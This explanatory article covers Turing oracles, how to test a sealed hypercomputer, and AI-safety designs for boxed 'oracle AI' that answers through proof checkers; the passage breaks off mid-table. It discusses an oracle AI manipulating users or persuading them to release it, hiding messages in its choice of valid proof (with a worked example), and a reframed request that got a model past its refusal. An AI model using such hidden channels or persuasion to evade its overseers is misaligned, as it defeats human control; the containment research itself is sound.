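# Turing oracles and boxed oracles: how to check answers from a machine more capable than its users

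## What a Turing oracle and a boxed oracle are

A Turing oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers, in a single step, any question of some fixed type, even if no computer program can answer them all. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in his 1938 doctoral thesis, and logicians still use it to compare how hard different unsolvable problems are. A boxed oracle is an AI system, proposed by AI safety researchers, that people would keep isolated and use only to answer questions. It might be far more intelligent than its users.

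Mathematicians can stipulate that a Turing oracle is right, but nobody can do that for a real machine. When a real machine gives people an answer they could not have worked out themselves, they have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether it is safe to use.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. The version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step, a fixed table takes the current state and the symbol under the reading head and determines what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Because the machine has unlimited tape and time, a bigger or faster computer won't help with a task that has been proved impossible for every Turing machine. Most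 computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which is that for any problem a step-by-step procedure can solve, there is a Turing machine that can solve it. Here, "program" and "Turing machine" mean the same thing.

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops. If it is still running after a year, the user has learned very little, since it might stop later.

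No program answers the question correctly in every case. To prove this, suppose a program H did. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input.

1. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
2. If H answers "never stops", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it either stops or loops forever. If it stops, H must have output "never stops", which is wrong. If it loops forever, H must have output "stops", which is also wrong. The same argument works against any candidate for H, so no single method can determine whether every program stops, although the question is easy to settle for many individual programs.

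### The oracle machine

After showing that such problems exist, Turing asked what would follow if something could solve them anyway. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), he imagined "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", which he called a kind of oracle. He declined to describe it further, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". A number-theoretic problem, in his sense, is a question of the form "for every natural number x, is there a natural number y such that a certain simple calculation on x and y gives zero?" The halting problem is an easier case, which asks only whether there is a step at which a program stops, so his oracle would solve it too. Textbooks today tend to use a halting oracle.

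An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can consult an oracle. When the machine enters a special state, the oracle settles whether the statement written on a marked part of the tape is true, and the machine moves to one of two other states depending on the answer. Every other step is mechanical. Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, prefers an equivalent picture in which the machine has a second, read-only tape that already contains all the oracle's answers. A computation that finishes reads only finitely many of them.

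Turing applied his earlier argument to oracle machines and showed that none can determine, for every machine with the same oracle, whether that machine will keep printing digits forever. An oracle can therefore be far more capable than its users, and always right about ordinary programs, yet unable to answer some questions about programs that use it.

Soare (2016) notes in *Turing Reducibility* that the passage took up about half a page. War work pulled Turing away from the subject almost at once. The American logician Emil Post took it up in 1944 and named the relation that made oracles useful. A problem A is *Turing reducible* to a problem B if an ordinary program could solve A given an oracle for B. The program may query the oracle as many times as needed and combine the answers in any way. If A reduces to B and B is solvable, then A is solvable too, so if A is unsolvable, B must be as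 well.

East Carolina University's *Turing Reductions* describes a program that finds the next prime after 24 using an oracle for the question "is this number prime?" The program submits 25, 26, 27 and 28, gets "no" each time, then submits 29, gets "yes", and returns 29. The program has no way to test for primes itself, so it can't detect a wrong answer. If the oracle falsely answered "no" for 29, the program would continue to 31 and return that instead.

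The same dependence is much starker with a halting oracle. Turing listed Fermat's last theorem, unproved in 1938, among the number-theoretic problems. A mathematician with a halting oracle could have written a program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers x, y and z and every exponent n above 2, and stops if it finds xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The mathematician could then have asked the oracle whether the program ever stops. The answer "no" would have settled a three-century-old problem without giving mathematicians a proof.

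People have disagreed about how literally to take the oracle. Copeland and Proudfoot (2000), in *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, describe it as a black box (a device known only by its inputs and outputs) added to an otherwise normal computer. They treat whether anyone could build one as an open question, though "a big if". Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, rejects the idea that an oracle is a component on a par with reading a symbol. He regards it as a mathematical tool, infinitely more powerful than anything a modern computer can do. Turing's own remark that the oracle cannot be a machine seems to support Hodges, at least on what Turing meant. But the dispute matters less for checking answers, because someone who came across such a box would still have to find out whether it worked.

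### An AI that only answers

In AI safety, the word "oracle" usually appears in the phrase "oracle AI". The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a major topic, credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it as a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions, with no ability to act in the world. The *box* is whatever enforces this restriction, from physical walls to limits on what the system may output.

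An oracle AI is attractive because it can affect the world only through its user, who is free to ignore it. An AI that acts on its own needs goals that people can live with, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, report the hope that an oracle AI would let people put off the problem of giving AI the right values, and might even help them solve it.

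Sarma and Hay also point out that writers on AI use "oracle" in two ways. It can mean the superintelligent question-answerer just described, or a module that a larger system queries about one subject. Their example of such a module is computer algebra software, which works out integrals and solves equations. This software has known design flaws, and Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI could exploit them to manipulate a user.

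Only the mathematical concept guarantees that an oracle is right; neither usage does. Notes on reductions from the University of Toronto state that the calling program may not look inside the black box but may "count on correct answers". A device that gets one instance wrong is not an oracle for that problem. The most important distinction is therefore between a device that is correct by definition and an AI that merely answers. Because both are called oracles, people may credit the AI with a reliability that only the definition provides. "Turing oracle" has a fixed meaning in computability theory but does not appear to have a settled one in AI safety, so it is best to keep the mathematical meaning.

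### Three questions about an answer

Suppose a boxed AI returns an answer that its users could not have found for themselves. They need to know three things:

1. Is the answer true?
2. Did the machine choose it for its effect on the people who read it?
3. Can the machine affect the world in any way other than by answering?

None of these three questions arises with a Turing oracle. Its answers are true by definition. A yes-or-no question about halting has exactly one correct answer, so the oracle never has to choose among several. An imaginary device also does nothing beyond what its definition specifies. With a real AI, all three questions are open, and settling one does not settle the others.

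People are most likely to underrate influence, because a machine can influence its readers without lying. There are thousands of true answers to the question of how to reduce deaths in a hospital, and the machine determines which of them the reader sees, how they are worded and what is left out. Sarma and Hay quote a warning from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that an advanced oracle AI could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would persuade them to grant it power or freedom. Good intentions would not protect anyone, since the AI could offer an end to poverty and disease instead of a bribe. Sarma and Hay add that answers that are hard to verify might be part of a plan the user never sees.

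Whether an oracle AI would try to act outside its answers is more contested. A LessWrong entry summarises an informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a system bent on accuracy could have reason to convert everything around it into computing hardware. Correct beliefs have to be selected from a huge number of wrong ones, and more computing power helps with the selection. The argument depends on the system pursuing accuracy as a goal out in the world. A program that answers questions without having any goals would have no reason to do this. The entry allows for such programs but classes them as calculators, not AIs. Users may not know which kind they have, and the proposed barriers are meant for that case.

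Even if the replies to all three questions are reassuring, a reader can still use the answer to do harm. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and wanted to be prepared. The model described the likely tactics, with examples of how each might sound. That list is as useful to a bully as to a victim, even if everything in it is true.

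Mattsson and colleagues went on to prove a version of this for games between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both players know the payoffs but may both lack the computing power to find their best strategies, and an AI gives them the same advice. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker who can compute anything she can will work it out too. He can then find his own just by solving a set of linear equations. An AI that fully helps the defender in every such game therefore also fully helps the attacker in every one.

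The theorem assumes a pure win-or-lose conflict and an AI that cannot tell the two parties apart. Few real conflicts are pure win-or-lose, but Mattsson and colleagues chose that case because "help" and "harm" have exact meanings there. They also found that when players lack facts instead of computing power, revealing part of the truth can help the defender and leave the attacker no better off. The theorem therefore shows that an answer can be unsafe even after someone has confirmed that it is true, but not that all good advice is dangerous.

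### Prover, verifier and certificate

Computer scientists use the term *prover* for a powerful party that claims an answer and tries to convince a weaker party that it is correct. The prover is treated as untrusted, which means the checking procedure has to work even if the prover lies.

The *verifier* is the weak side, a program or person that decides whether to accept the claim. It could not have found the answer alone, but people can trust it, usually because it is simple enough for them to understand completely.

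A *certificate* is extra information that lets the verifier confirm an answer quickly. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate, because the verifier can multiply them and get 8,051. This check works no matter where the factors came from or what the prover wanted. A written proof can be a certificate for a mathematical theorem. One of the better-known proposals for using an untrusted AI is to keep it in a box that releases only proofs that a checker has accepted.

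Not every correct answer has a certificate. If a program stops, the number of steps it takes can serve as one, because the verifier can run the program for that many steps and watch it stop, though the wait may be enormous. But no verifier can have certificates for all the programs that never stop. Suppose a verifier accepted a certificate for every such program and never accepted a false one. Then an ordinary program could alternate between running a given program for one more step and testing the next possible string of symbols as a certificate that it never stops. Eventually either the given program would stop or the verifier would accept a certificate. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So for any verifier that accepts no false certificates, there are programs for which a Turing oracle would truthfully answer "never stops" but the verifier would accept no certificate.

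## Testing a sealed box that claims to know more than we do

No verifier has certificates for every program that never stops, so people who received a halting oracle could not check every answer and would have to judge the device partly by its record. Logicians and computer scientists have argued about how much people could learn from such a record, usually by imagining a sealed *hypercomputer*, a machine that computes something no Turing machine can.

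### Boxes from outer space

In his 1958 textbook *Computability and Unsolvability*, the American logician Martin Davis asked how we could ever rule out being presented with such a device one day, "perhaps by some extraterrestrial visitors" (quoted in Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, 2007). He did not ask in that passage how we would test one.

In *Crystal Ball Theory*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, the logician Harvey Friedman (2004) turned the idea into a testing problem. He imagines a lead-shielded device found in the Nevada desert with a keyboard, a screen and a message from "Hyperaliens". Breaking the shield would destroy the contents. The user types in a Turing machine, and within moments the screen shows whether it halts when started on an empty tape. The Turing machine may have at most 100 quadruples, which are the lines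 of its table, each listing a state, a symbol, an action and the next state. The Hyperaliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers.

Friedman later wrote that 100 was only his best guess at a size that would still allow interesting questions. But having some limit is important because there are only finitely many machines within it. A finite list of the right answers therefore exists, and no theorem forbids a device that contains it. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, accepted that the limit removes the usual conceptual objections to hypercomputers.

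Whether a small machine halts can still be a very hard question. Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* describes a machine that goes through every proof in some formal system and halts if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. If the system is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms of ZFC. Friedman was confident that a few hundred quadruples would be enough even for a much stronger system, ZFC plus an axiom that there is a measurable cardinal, an enormous kind of infinite number, and he hoped for 100. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presented an explicit machine for ZFC with 7,910 states, and others have since found smaller ones.

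Wei Dai, a computer engineer, dropped the size limit. In Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Dai wanted to know whether a rational person could then believe the aliens, but the discussion soon turned to what the scientists' tests could have been.

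### What a tester learns by running the program

A run that stops shows that "halts" was the right answer and "never halts" the wrong one.

Confirming the answer "never halts" requires a proof, because no run, however long, can show that a program never stops. For some programs the proof is easy, for instance when the machine returns to the same state and tape and must therefore repeat itself. For others, finding a proof might require solving an open problem in mathematics.

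Even a correct "halts" may be impossible to confirm in practice, because the program may run for more steps than any computer could execute. Leitsch and colleagues prove that if a problem is undecidable but every "yes" has a proof, as with halting, then no computable function of the question's length can limit how long the shortest proof is. If there were such a limit, a program could decide the problem by checking every proof up to that length and answering "no" if none worked. So some true answers have proofs far too long for anyone to read.

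### Questions with known answers

The obvious test is to ask what mathematicians already know. Friedman proposed this for an imaginary computer made of colliding particles, before he invented the crystal ball, and the same questions would suit either. His list included these:

- A machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem never halts.
- A machine that searches for a map needing more than four colours never halts.
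- A machine that searches for 26 sporadic simple groups (exceptional algebraic structures that fit none of the regular families) halts, because there are exactly 26.
- A machine that searches for 27 of them never halts.

The last two are useful together because their programs are nearly identical but the right answers differ, and mathematicians needed an enormous amount of work to find out why. Friedman thought that correct answers to questions like these, and to every other deep theorem that fits in 100 quadruples, would be overwhelming evidence that the computer was reliable. He also admitted that why this would be such good evidence was a deep question.

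The busy beaver numbers give testers many more cases. The fifth is the largest number of steps that any halting five-state, two-symbol machine takes before it stops. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that this number is 47,176,870, so a machine of this kind that is still running after that many steps will run forever. Testers could now check the box's answer for any of the roughly 17 trillion possible five-state, two-symbol machines.

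But whoever built the box could use the same number. An ordinary computer that ran each machine for 47,176,870 steps would pass all of these tests. Taranovsky (2004) points out more generally in *Re: On Hypercomputation* that, for any size of machine, some halting machine of that size runs longest. Someone who knew which one it was could let it finish, count the steps, and run any other machine of that size for as long. If the other machine had not stopped by then, it never would. This method is computable once the size is fixed, though it might take an absurd amount of time, and a fast imitation would probably need a table that grows exponentially with the size of the machines. Any finite test has a largest question, so a long enough finite computation, or a big enough table, can always give the same answers as an oracle.

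The mathematician Timothy Chow put the same objection in a story. In Chow (2004), *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, a rival group of extraterrestrials arrives and calls the Hyperaliens charlatans. The rivals say the Hyperaliens monitored human mathematics, worked out which answers people can verify, and stored those answers in the box. They offer an ordinary computer instead, 10^100 times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between choosing to believe one group and choosing to believe the other.

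### Random questions and consistency checks

Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, replied that testers should choose the questions at random so that nobody could have prepared the answers. He presumed that most small machines would not be hard in any relevant way, so he could not simply draw them at random.

A day later Friedman described what he had in mind, this time for a ball that accepts 200 quadruples. Mathematicians around the world agree on a family of statements, one for each 100-bit number n, that all seem deep enough to attract top researchers. Officials draw about 100 values of n at random and offer a prize for settling each statement. People eventually claim every prize, after about a century on average, and the crystal ball gives the right answer each time. Friedman concluded that the ball is correct, at least for that family.

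It matters that people claim every prize, because if mathematicians had settled only 60 of the 100 statements, the test would cover only the kind that people can solve, and the ball might be useless on the rest. Friedman also imagined a proof that no circuit small enough to fit in the Milky Way could settle randomly chosen members of the family, which would rule out a hidden table or a merely fast computer. But the mathematicians also fit in the Milky Way, and they settled every statement they were given. Friedman concluded from this that human intelligence must go well beyond any deterministic computer, a conclusion he called startling. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to doubt that all the conditions of the test could hold at once.

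Testers can also look for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing any answers. They could ask whether program A halts, whether program B halts, and whether a third program halts if it alternates between running A and B and stops when either one stops. If the box answered "never halts" for both A and B but "halts" for the third program, at least one answer would be wrong. Friedman suggested comparing devices in a similar way. If a second group of aliens brought a competing crystal ball, the two should agree about every machine. He also thought that if Chow's rivals were right about the fraud, they should be able to name a machine on which the first ball fails.

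Checking the answers for contradictions exposes careless errors but would miss a set of false answers that someone had made consistent. Two boxes might also agree because they contain the same mistakes.

### What 300 correct answers are worth

Suppose testers draw 300 questions at random from a pool and the box answers all of them correctly. If the box were wrong on a fraction p of the pool, the chance of it getting all 300 right would be (1 − p)^300. For an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 0.049, so a box with an error rate of 1% or more would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on this pool is below about 1%.

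In general, n correct answers out of n put the error rate below roughly 3/n. The 100 trials in Friedman's story would give a limit of 3%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million questions, or more than 340 years at the one query an hour that Dai's aliens allow. Testing also uses up the answers that the Hyperaliens guarantee. After 300 test questions, 700 guaranteed answers remain, and with an error rate just under 1%, about seven of those would be wrong.

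This calculation assumes that the important question is like the test questions. Suppose the builders made the box correct for every 100-bit number except one. There are about 10^30 such numbers, so the chance that 300 random draws include the exception is less than one in 10^27. If the exception was the question its users most wanted answered, their 300 successes would be no evidence that the box had answered it correctly. People don't choose important questions at random, and a builder who had studied mathematicians could guess that somebody would ask about the Riemann hypothesis.

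Friedman's partial remedy was to test "locally", on random variants of the statement people care about. This seems better than testing on unrelated mathematics, since a box that was bad at that sort of question would probably fail. But it wouldn't catch a builder who had rigged only the answer to the original statement.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

Leitsch and colleagues suggest using problems that are hard to solve but easy to create, and whose answers are easy to check, so testers don't need to know the answers beforehand. Factoring a huge number is one such problem.

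In *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, the programmer Hal Finney (2005) pointed out that problems of this kind belong to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. If they are, and the aliens have found a fast method for every NP problem, they could have put it in the box. The box would then solve every easily checked problem without being a halting oracle. Finney found this much easier to believe than a real oracle. Testing the box on problems that people had already solved would not help either, since success might only show that it had somewhat more computing power than humanity.

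Dai replied that testers could use the box itself to search for a proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't. A proof that they differ would rule out Finney's alternative, and it would be valid wherever it came from. Dai also suggested that testers could choose a solution first and then build a random hard problem around it. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and there are ways to generate maps for which the maker already knows that route.

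The planted solutions let testers mark answers that they could not otherwise check, since there is no known quick way to confirm that a given route is the shortest. But planted solutions don't answer Finney's worry. If P equals NP, an ordinary program could also find the shortest route quickly, by repeatedly checking whether there is a route below some length and narrowing the range. A more powerful method, called an interactive proof, uses random questions to expose false claims, but the problems it can check are still far easier than the halting problem.

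Finney added a practical point. A box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money, oracle or not.

### Whether the box could establish a theorem

Davis and Friedman disagreed about what people would know if a well-tested box answered an open question. Davis used the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He believed he could write a machine of about 100 quadruples that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. If the box returned "doesn't halt", that would mean the conjecture is true, but Davis evidently thought nobody would regard it as proved. He added that it would be "another matter" if the aliens explained how their device worked.

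Friedman replied that after suitable experiments people would have a kind of "proof", less convincing than one would hope but substantially more convincing than anything we know in science and engineering outside mathematics. (He wrote that this proof would show the conjecture to be false, apparently a slip, since "doesn't halt" in Davis's example means that the conjecture is true.) He also doubted that understanding the device would add much certainty.

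In *Tangential Epistemological Comment* (2004), the philosopher Allen Hazen objects to calling the result proof. He would call it evidence, though he allows that it might justify more confidence than most published proofs do, because authors and referees make mistakes. He compares it with hearsay in court. A reliable friend's report of an overheard conversation may rationally persuade someone more than the testimony of an eyewitness with poor sight, yet the court admits the eyewitness and excludes the hearsay. On this view, proof is a particular kind of evidence, not just any evidence that is very convincing.

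Chow objected to more than the terminology. He proposed a "Finite Verification Thesis", which holds that a result people can check with a finite physical procedure has a certainty that other results cannot have. The philosopher Toby Ord saw no reason to accept this thesis. In *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), he imagined a machine whose answers people had used for 1,000 years without finding an error, even when checking them with the most powerful ordinary computers. He asked whether Chow would still refuse to accept the machine's answers if physics also explained how it worked.

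Chow said he would trust such a machine to some extent, but not as he trusts that 34 × 27 = 918. If the machine reported that a search for a contradiction in ZFC never halts, someone who believes that ZFC is inconsistent could reply that the machine had made a mistake, and that the physical theory behind it was therefore wrong. Chow argued that no experiment could decide whether the machine had revealed a mathematical truth or refuted the theory of how it works. A finite search could still prove the sceptic right by finding a contradiction, but it could never prove the sceptic wrong.

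Chow's argument seems to apply to ordinary computers too. Chow (2004) raised this problem himself in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asking how we know that a computer multiplies when nobody has checked it on every multiplication. He later answered by distinguishing interpolation from extrapolation. If a computer works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, people can reasonably expect it to work at 30, and they could test it there. They would be rash to expect it to work at 120. Any particular multiplication is a finite task that someone could check, but a verdict of "never halts" covers infinitely many steps, so Chow thought that trusting it must involve extrapolating a theory beyond anything people could test.

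Friedman and Chow disagreed less than the exchange first suggests. Chow agreed that testers might find out, with high probability, whether a box was right about programs stopping within 10^100 steps, and that people could then exploit its power within that limit. He denied only that they could find out more than this. Friedman's comparison with science seems fair for questions that resemble the tested ones, because scientists also generalise from finite samples. It is much less convincing if someone may have planted a false answer. That is a good reason to agree with Davis that an explanation is valuable, since people who understood how the box produced its answers could look for the false answer directly instead of hoping to find it by chance.

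Taranovsky thought an explanation would probably come first anyway. In his version, which has no aliens, physicists have a theory that makes many coherent predictions, some of which depend on facts about infinite sets, and experiments keep confirming them. The theory and the experiments also settle outstanding problems, mostly with proofs that people can follow. He expected mathematicians to accept such results as they accept the four colour theorem, which rests on a computer calculation that nobody has checked by hand.

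### A reasoner who rules the box out in advance

In Dai's story, a program in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids people to buy the boxes because it assigns zero probability to the existence of a halting oracle. The program attributes the sample's correct answers to chance, however many it returns.

The program uses the *universal distribution*, a formal version of the idea that simple explanations are more likely. It gives every computable explanation of the evidence a starting probability that halves with each extra bit needed to write the explanation down. A true halting oracle is not computable, so it is not among these explanations and its starting probability is zero. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is proportional to the starting probability multiplied by how well the explanation predicts the evidence, so no evidence can raise the oracle's probability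 above zero.

Dai thought that people would not, and should not, be this stubborn. But including oracles among the possible explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the new distribution assigns zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for machines with oracles, and the same thing happens at every higher level. He had tried measuring simplicity by the length of a description in set theory instead, but that assigned zero probability to a device that decides every statement of set theory.

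In the replies to Dai's post, Moshe Looks suggested that the guardian program could accept the weaker claim that the box works for programs up to some large size S. Dai answered that the program would give this claim a probability of only about 2^−S, because solving the halting problem for all programs of up to S bits is equivalent to knowing the first S bits of a number called Chaitin's omega, and no program much shorter than S bits can produce those. Even if testers had somehow confirmed the box on every program of up to a million bits, the guardian program would put the chance that it worked for programs 100 bits longer at 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, whereas most people would expect it to keep working.

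Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, replied that a finite mind can't distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so a good theory of induction should treat the two alike. He thought Dai had found a flaw in one formal theory, not in induction itself. Finney considered letting the evidence overturn the theory but decided to keep it. He argued that faking the tests would take extremely large numbers, while a real oracle would take an actual infinity, so anyone who accepts the universal distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating.

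Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different defence when the debate resumed in Dai (2009), *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He argued that the universal distribution is meant to predict about as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and doesn't assume that the world is computable. If a person's reasoning is itself computable, then the mixture already includes the probabilities of someone who comes to trust the box, and the universal distribution can do worse than that person by at most a fixed total amount. It might therefore expect the same answers as the believer without containing the hypothesis that the box is an oracle. Dai objected that people can reason with quantities they can't calculate, such as one divided by the hundredth busy beaver number, and he thought this might give them an advantage.

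He also argued that no distribution could be truly universal. For any well-defined distribution, there is a first object, in alphabetical order, to which it gives less than some extremely small probability that is easy to write down. The previous sentence is a short description of that object, so a distribution that favoured everything with a short description would have given it a much higher probability.

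A reasoner could avoid the original trap by giving oracles a small probability above zero. Suppose that probability is one in a billion and the only alternative is a box that guesses by tossing a coin. About 30 correct answers would make the two equally likely, since 2^30 is just over a billion. But this doesn't help the reasoner tell an oracle from Taranovsky's imitation, which gives the same answers as an oracle on every question in the test. Both explanations predict those answers equally well, so no number of correct answers can change the odds between them.

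### Which false answers a tester could expose

Even if nobody can verify that a box is an oracle, testers might be able to show that it isn't one. Leitsch and colleagues recommend a set of problems whose answers people have already proved, some "yes" and some "no". One wrong answer refutes the claim, unless the box is supposed to make random errors. They would also time each answer. If the time did not depend on how complex the known proofs were, the box would be behaving differently from an ordinary program that searches for proofs, although a table of stored answers would show the same pattern.

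Even refutation is guaranteed only when the box wrongly returns "never halts", because the program will eventually stop. If the box wrongly returns "halts", the tester may wait forever.

Testers could try to close this gap by asking the box for a number of steps within which the program stops, even if the box only answers yes or no. They write a new program that runs the original for 2 steps, stops if the original has stopped, and otherwise loops forever, and they ask the box whether the new program halts. They repeat this with 4 steps, 8 steps and so on until the box answers "halts". They then run the original program for that number of steps to see whether it stops, which in principle exposes the false answer.

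The test fails if the box never confirms that the program halts within some limit. If the original program never stops, the box could falsely answer "halts" for it and then truthfully answer "never halts" for every limit the testers try. The testers would never know whether the first answer was false or the program just runs for an extremely long time.

There is a weaker ability for which any error can be exposed. Given a program that outputs either 0 or 1 if it stops, the box must predict the output. If the program never stops, the box may return either digit. Anyone can show that a prediction is wrong by running the program until it stops. No ordinary program has this ability, by a variant of the halting problem argument. If one did, a second program could use it to predict the second program's own output and then output the opposite digit.

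So people could make a precise claim about a box that no Turing machine could satisfy and that a single finite run could refute. This claim is weaker than the claim that the box is a halting oracle. Testers who wanted to refute the stronger claim would face another obstacle, because someone who owned the weaker box could use it to imitate a halting oracle. The owner could go through the statements of arithmetic one at a time, asking the box about a program that outputs 1 if it finds a proof of the statement and 0 if it finds a disproof. The owner would treat the box's digit as settling the statement and use the result as an assumption from then on. If the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, this would produce a complete set of answers about halting that no proof from those axioms could contradict, even though some of the answers might be false.

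## Asking only for answers that come with a certificate

A black box's next answer could be false, however many correct answers it has already given. People can guard against this by requiring a certificate with every answer and checking it with a small program. They then have to trust the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code, rather than the oracle, which nobody understands.

Mathematical proofs suit this arrangement well. A formal proof is a list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker confirms that every line obeys the rules and that the last line is the theorem people asked about. A computer can do this routinely, even if finding the proof would take mathematicians centuries.

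### A verifier that outputs one bit

Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, arrives at this design through an unfinished dialogue. Alice thinks that an AI which only answers questions is obviously safe, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to cause harm. She starts with a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and she tightens the restrictions until the AI may send only a few bits. She would use them to ask which of two policies gives the world a better chance of getting through the arrival of powerful AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI could use its answer to steer the future towards another hostile AI. Alice then stops asking for advice, and her final version works like this:

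1. People choose a theorem and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice.
2. The AI looks for a proof and sends what it finds to a verifier.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the verifier.

Bob agrees that this "might actually work", though he immediately calls it useless, because people seldom know exactly which theorem they need.

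Alice's question about the two policies also has a one-bit answer, so the shortness of the answer can't be what changed Bob's mind. The AI could name either policy, and nobody could tell whether it had named the better one. With the theorem, a correct verifier outputs 1 only if a proof exists, however intelligent or malicious the AI is.

In 2022 Simon Fischer described a similar arrangement, in which a theorem checker receives the AI's proof, releases one bit and discards the proof. He then extended it from theorems to every problem in NP and called the result an *NP-Oracle*.

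A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if there is a fast checking program that accepts some certificate whenever the right answer is "yes" and accepts none whenever it is "no". "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

For example, suppose people want to know whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They give the map to the AI, which sends a colouring to the checker. The checker looks at each pair of neighbours and outputs 1 if every pair has different colours. A map of 100 countries, each in one piece, has about 5 × 10^47 possible colourings, so the AI may face an enormous search, but the checker has to look at no more than 294 pairs of neighbours.

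The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers. A valid colouring shows that three colours are enough for a map. If three aren't enough, the AI has no colouring to send, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that would work for every such map.

NP still covers many problems. Fischer's examples include proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws in programs and breaking codes.

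### Why the users don't get to read the proof

The reason to destroy even a valid proof is that a theorem with one proof has many, and the AI chooses which to submit. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) emphasises that even if the box leaks nothing, the AI can still affect the world through its answers. If the checker passed on a valid proof, it would also pass on whatever the AI had expressed by choosing that one.

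A long proof leaves plenty of room for a hidden message. Suppose it contains 80 separate pairs of neighbouring lines that could be swapped without making the proof invalid. Those swaps alone give 2^80 valid proofs, so the choice among them can carry 80 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text. The AI could also pad the proof with true but irrelevant lines. In the standard numerical code for letters, 104 and 105 stand for "h" and "i", so adding the lines 104 = 104 and 105 = 105 would spell "hi" and leave the proof valid. The checker could reject lines that the proof never uses, but it would be very hard to remove every choice that makes no logical difference.

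A hidden greeting is harmless, but it isn't clear how much damage a choice of proof could do. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* pessimistically assumes that at least one output the oracle could give would eventually lead to its release. If so, a proof checker makes people safe only if no such output is a valid proof, and nobody can inspect every valid proof in advance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also doubts machine-checkable proofs, because any checking mechanism probably has weaknesses, "especially if the outputs are ever shown to a human".

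The AI's choice of certificate matters more obviously when the certificate is a design. Thousands of circuits might satisfy the same specification, and people would build the one the AI picked.

Discarding the certificate prevents all of this, because the users receive only a 0 or a 1. But they also lose most of what they wanted. A mathematician may be glad to know that a theorem has a proof, but an engineer who learns only that some circuit meets the specification still doesn't have the circuit.

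### Making the question determine the answer

The engineer can recover the circuit by asking more questions about possible solutions, one digit at a time. Paul Christiano described this method in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), noting that being able to find out whether solutions exist is nearly as good as being given one.

First, people need to specify exactly which certificate they want. They can ask for the shortest one and, if several are equally short, the first of those in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1. The question alone then determines the answer, even though nobody knows it yet. Such an answer is *predetermined*, so the oracle can give it or withhold it but cannot choose it.

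The AI can't just send this certificate out through the checker, because the checker could confirm that it was valid but not that it was the first. People therefore reconstruct it from a series of one-bit answers.

A small example shows how this works. Take three variables, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

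The question is whether any values make all three bracketed parts, called clauses, true. If x1 is 0, the first clause requires x2 to be 1, and the third then requires x3 to be 0. If x1 is 1, the second clause requires x3 to be 1, and the third then requires x2 to be 0. Written in order, the only solutions are 010 and 101. An oracle that was free to return either would have exactly one bit of choice. (All three digits differ between the two solutions, but the first digit settles the other two.)

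The first solution in alphabetical order is 010. People can extract it with three questions, and each time the checker discards whatever the AI sends and releases only one bit:

| Question | Right answer | What the checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution beginning 0? | Yes | 010 begins with 0 and satisfies every clause |
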